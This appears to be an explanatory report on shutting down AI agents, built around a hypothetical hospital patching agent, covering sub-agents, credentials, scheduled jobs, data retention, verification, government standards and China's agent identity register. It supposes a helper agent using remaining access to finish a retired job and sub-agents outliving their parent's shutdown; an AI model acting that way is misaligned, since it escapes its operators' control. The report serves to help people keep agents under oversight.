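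Stopping the main agent may not stop the sub-agents it started, so the hospital may have to shut down each one separately. *L3M* (2026) presents software for running agents, which retires sub-agents before the agent that started them. That order seems safer because the main agent may hold the only list of its sub-agents.

A helper may also have a second job. Suppose the one at the north site also checks backups, under a separate approval from the backup team. Deleting it would stop work the hospital still wants, but if staff leave it alone, it might use its remaining access to finish the retired job. Zhu and Wang propose letting such a helper continue only after formally moving it to the backup team's approval, which has to be sufficient without the old one.

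### Handing over the work

The hospital has to decide separately whether each of the agent's three jobs should continue. Somebody has to keep installing updates. A person could take over removing old accounts. The hospital could end the staff monitoring, but somebody would still have to close the open cases.

The updates are the hardest job to hand over. Two of the six administrators are now on other projects, so patching every server by hand would take about four and a half weeks instead of three.

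*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's scope when a full stop would cause significant loss, on terms the parties agree in advance. The hospital could end the account removals and monitoring on day 90 and let the agent install updates for another month while staff prepare. The hospital would need to set a firm end date and rehearse working without the agent, or it may find the agent as hard to give up as the NHS found Palantir.

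### Removing access

Cancelling an agent's credential does not remove its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses "revocation" for ending an agent's active session and "de-provisioning" for permanently removing its identity and entitlements. At the hospital, the log server might still list "patching agent, north site" as an approved user after the agent's key stops working. A new agent later given the same name could inherit that access.

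Scheduled jobs can keep running after both steps. Suppose the agent set every server to install updates at 2 a.m. on Sundays. If each server runs that job under its own administrator account, the job will continue even after the hospital cancels every credential the agent held. Short-lived tokens do not prevent this, because the job does not use them.

Organisations often leave credentials active even when they have a pressing reason to cancel them. The security company GitGuardian looks for passwords and keys that people have accidentally published. In January 2026 it retested credentials that had leaked and worked in 2022, and over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, according to *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and few of these credentials can have belonged to AI agents, but the repeated tests on the same credentials are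 fairly good evidence that access outlasts the need for it.

GitGuardian blames fear of outages, since replacing a key can break whatever uses it. The hospital could have the same worry if other software had come to rely on the agent's key. It could suspend the key for a week to see what stops working, then cancel it permanently.

Other systems also connect to the agent. The log server, for example, may use its own credential to send records to the supplier's storage. The hospital can't stop these transfers by cancelling anything on the agent's side, so somebody has to switch them off at the log server.

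### What to delete and what to keep

Staff should copy the list of servers from the agent's notes into the hospital's own records, because they will need it in the next emergency. They should delete the notes on who uses each server and the findings about individual nurses, apart from what the open cases require. The helpers may have separate memories, and backups and the supplier may hold further copies.

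*L3M* removes an agent's authority first and its memory later. In between, staff can take what they need from the notes while the agent can no longer act on them. The delay also makes the second step easy to forget, so the hospital should set a date for it.

Deleting everything would destroy evidence that people may still need. A nurse facing a disciplinary hearing needs to know which logs the agent read and how it reached its conclusion. The doctor who lost an account needs a record of who approved the removal. NIST's *Govern*, a guidance page for the US agency's AI risk framework, warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase an organisation's risk, because regulators or investigators may later need the system.

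NIST's list of material that an organisation may have to preserve includes usernames and passwords. These are safe to archive only if they no longer work, so the hospital should cancel them first. The archive also needs its own limits, because it will contain the same staff data that tempted the privacy officer on day 80. The hospital could put somebody from outside the departments that used the agent in charge of the archive, restrict its use to audits and legal claims, and set a deletion date.

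### Checking the result

Somebody outside the patching team should then look for signs that the shutdown failed. They could try the old keys, search the servers for the agent's jobs, and watch for at least a month in case something runs only occasionally.

Zhu and Wang's method allows three results: the agent's authority has ended, it has not ended, or nobody can tell. Missing evidence always leads to the third result, however long the operator waits. Suppose the agent sent requests to remove accounts to an outside payroll company that does not let customers inspect its queue. The hospital should record that part of the shutdown as unproven, even if nothing has happened for weeks.

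Checking each system separately can miss a command in transit. The hospital's server might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a last command, and the payroll company might report an empty inbox just before that command arrives. Both reports would be true when made, so the checker has to match the messages that one system sent with those that the other received.

Proving that an agent's data has been deleted is harder than proving that its access has ended. A checker can show that a key no longer works or that a particular database no longer contains the agent's notes, but searching the hospital's own computers cannot rule out a copy elsewhere. The supplier can sign a statement and let an auditor inspect its storage, but this covers only the places the auditor looks. Australia's privacy regulator confirmed the deletion of the national COVIDSafe database while copies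 remained in state health records. Even a deletion as large as Wuxi's can include only the copies that officials know about.

### What a shutdown cannot undo

*L3M* can return an agent to an earlier point and restore files it changed, but it cannot take back a web request or anything else that has left the machine. The hospital could restore a deleted account from a backup, but it could not undo a night shift when a doctor could not open a patient's records, or make a manager forget an accusation against a nurse.

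If the agent's supplier used the hospital's logs to train a model, deleting the logs would not remove what the model learned from them. The supplier could train a new model without the logs, which is expensive, or try to remove the information from the existing one. Removal is difficult to prove, because a test can show only that the model did not output the information in response to particular questions. A ban on training in the original contract, like the one in Palantir's contract with the NHS, is much more useful than a request for deletion at the end.

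Staff skills also fade while an agent does the work. By day 90, the hospital's administrators have hardly patched a server by hand in almost three months, and anyone who joined in that time may never have done it. Cancelling the agent's access doesn't restore these skills. The hospital could have staff patch a few important servers themselves every month, which would take up some of the time the agent saves but would keep a shutdown possible.

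### What official frameworks require

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) sets out what the country's government agencies must do when they retire an AI system. They have to:

- define which components they will shut down, disable or reuse, and why
- analyse the effects on their operations, the people involved and their legal obligations
- tell employees, partners and users in advance
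- keep compliance records, including those from the retirement itself
- disable the system's computing resources, wipe or reconfigure its servers and storage, and end its cloud services with no data remaining
- document the process and give a final report to those concerned

The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents, *Decommission*, also requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs.

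Together these rules cover much of the hospital's list, but they cover access less fully because neither text's section on decommissioning explicitly mentions cancelling credentials or scheduled jobs. The rules also don't require an independent check of the result, which is surprising given that a regulator in the same country did one for COVIDSafe. The instruction to remove or repurpose logs could conflict with the duty to keep records, unless the agency first copies what it needs into an archive.

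The option to "repurpose" is risky in a shutdown rule. Reusing a server avoids waste, but reusing an agent's logs or tools could permit function creep after the original justification has ended. An agency that wants to reuse logs or tools should have to approve the new purpose separately.

NIST's more general framework calls for organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to have processes for retiring them safely and "in a manner that does not increase risks". The guidance suggests that a retirement policy cover connected systems, business continuity, data retention, possible investigations and the move to a replacement. NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, which collects this guidance, describes its suggestions as voluntary, and NIST is updating the framework.

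Few organisations seem ready to shut down their AI agents. In an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% of organisations had agents running that they had not known about. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, commissioned the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, most organisations would have trouble with the first step of a shutdown, which is finding the agents.

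### China's national register of agents

Finding every agent is harder still for a government, since agents are cheap to create and work across many organisations. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, present a national identity system that China had already built and planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It links each registered agent to a verified person or organisation without telling the companies it deals with who that is. For an individual, it works like this:

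1. The person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but no name.
3. The Center links that number to the cryptographic key of each agent the person registers, and issues a credential for the agent.
4. The agent shows proof of the credential when it contacts a service that requires one. The service learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who.

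Neither the Center nor the ministry can identify the person alone, so a legal authority has to get the reference number from the Center and then the name from the ministry.

The register could help the authorities stop a harmful agent quickly by revoking its credential. Services that check credentials do so on each call, so they would reject the agent's next one. But registration is voluntary, and services that don't require a credential would still accept the agent's calls. Revocation also doesn't stop an agent from running on its owner's computers. If the hospital's agent were on the register, the authorities could cut it off from outside services that check credentials, but it could keep changing accounts on the hospital's own servers.

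Helpers that use the same connection to the register as their main agent share its key. If the helper at the north site made a faulty update, an investigator could trace it to the five agents sharing the key but not to that helper, and would presumably have to cut off all five to stop it.

He and colleagues warn of function creep, in which a power to trace agents in serious criminal cases could spread to minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. They describe the power to revoke credentials as a "pseudonymous kill switch" over all of one person's agents. The Center may use this power only after a formal request from an authorised government agency, but nothing technical prevents it from acting without one. The rules for China's health codes had the same weakness, which let officials in Zhengzhou turn bank depositors' codes red. He and colleagues say it is still unsettled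 which agencies can make a request and how a blocked person could appeal.

They recommend an independent oversight body with real enforcement power, regular reviews and sunset provisions for the scope of tracing, and published statistics on how often authorities use it. They want similar controls on revocation, but they do not describe any of these measures as part of the system. An oversight body would also have trouble auditing traces, because the ministry and the Center keep separate logs that nobody can currently combine to reconstruct a complete trace. Letting the overseers combine them would improve the audit, but it would also create another body able to identify people.

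One of the account's authors founded and runs a company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The others work for state bodies involved in the system. They acknowledge these ties, and they decline to judge whether China's courts restrain the authorities enough to justify the system. Their criticisms are more persuasive because they have an interest in the system's success, but outsiders cannot inspect it to check the rest of the account.

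China is also moving ahead with other plans for identifying agents. In June 2026 its standards authority announced seven guidance documents on how agents connect, partly to address weak traceability, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). By late July more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received identity codes, according to 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

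The proposed sunset provisions would limit what the authorities may trace, but would not end the register. If a tracing power expired, the ministry would still have the names and the Center would still have the links to people's agents, so a new law could let the authorities use both immediately. A more complete sunset provision would also require the Center to delete the links for agents their owners have retired, after whatever period investigators can justify.
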